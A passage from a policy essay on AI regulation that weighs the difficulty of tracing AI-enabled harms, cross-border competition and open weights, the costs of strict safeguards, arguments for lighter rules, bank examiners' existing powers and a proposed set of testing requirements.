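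Harm from AI can also be harder to trace. Investigators knew which aircraft had crashed and could read its flight data. If a criminal uses several chatbots to write scam messages, nobody may be able to tell which one wrote the message that fooled a victim. A penalty for each harmful case, like Taiwan's fine for each unverified ad, would then be hard to apply. Regulators could instead penalise breaches they can observe, such as skipping a required test or failing to keep records, though a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

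Developers also have competitors in other countries. A national rule can cover every company that sells in the country, including foreign ones, but it cannot stop someone abroad from using a less careful developer's model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. An international agreement would address these problems more directly. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an agreement to slow AI development, though the campaign is still far from producing a treaty.

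Strict controls also have drawbacks for users. The OCC expects AI to help banks detect fraud, serve customers faster and offer credit to more people, so delaying a useful system can do harm too. Automation helped Black-owned businesses get loans during the pandemic. Companies should therefore count the harmless actions that a safeguard blocks and measure the time it adds, and regulators should be willing to relax a rule when these drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents.

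### The case for lighter rules

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Sacks argued that the United States had to remove bureaucratic obstacles to win the AI race. On this view, slow domestic rules could leave foreign companies that the rules do not reach in control of the technology.

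Supporters of lighter rules also argue that companies have their own reasons to be careful. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", Basu reported. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

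The low rates of suspicious loans at Square and Intuit support the argument about trust, as does OpenAI's cancelled release. But concern for reputation did not prevent the gaps in Knight's and Citigroup's controls. It also protects people less when they are not customers, as when a criminal uses a model to attack someone else's computer.

Another objection is that detailed rules produce paperwork and become outdated. The law firm Davis Polk noted that many people considered the 2011 bank guidance too prescriptive, yet unclear in important areas. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely. If so, regulators could apply existing powers to AI instead of writing separate rules.

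Those powers help only if examiners use them, and JPMorgan's examiners were slow to do so. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance.

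The six requirements partly meet the objection about detailed rules, because they leave developers free to choose and replace their tests. A law could require a company to rescale its limit whenever it changes a test, without specifying the limit or the test. For a developer that already keeps its earlier models, the extra cost would mostly be the computing power and staff time to run two tests instead of one.
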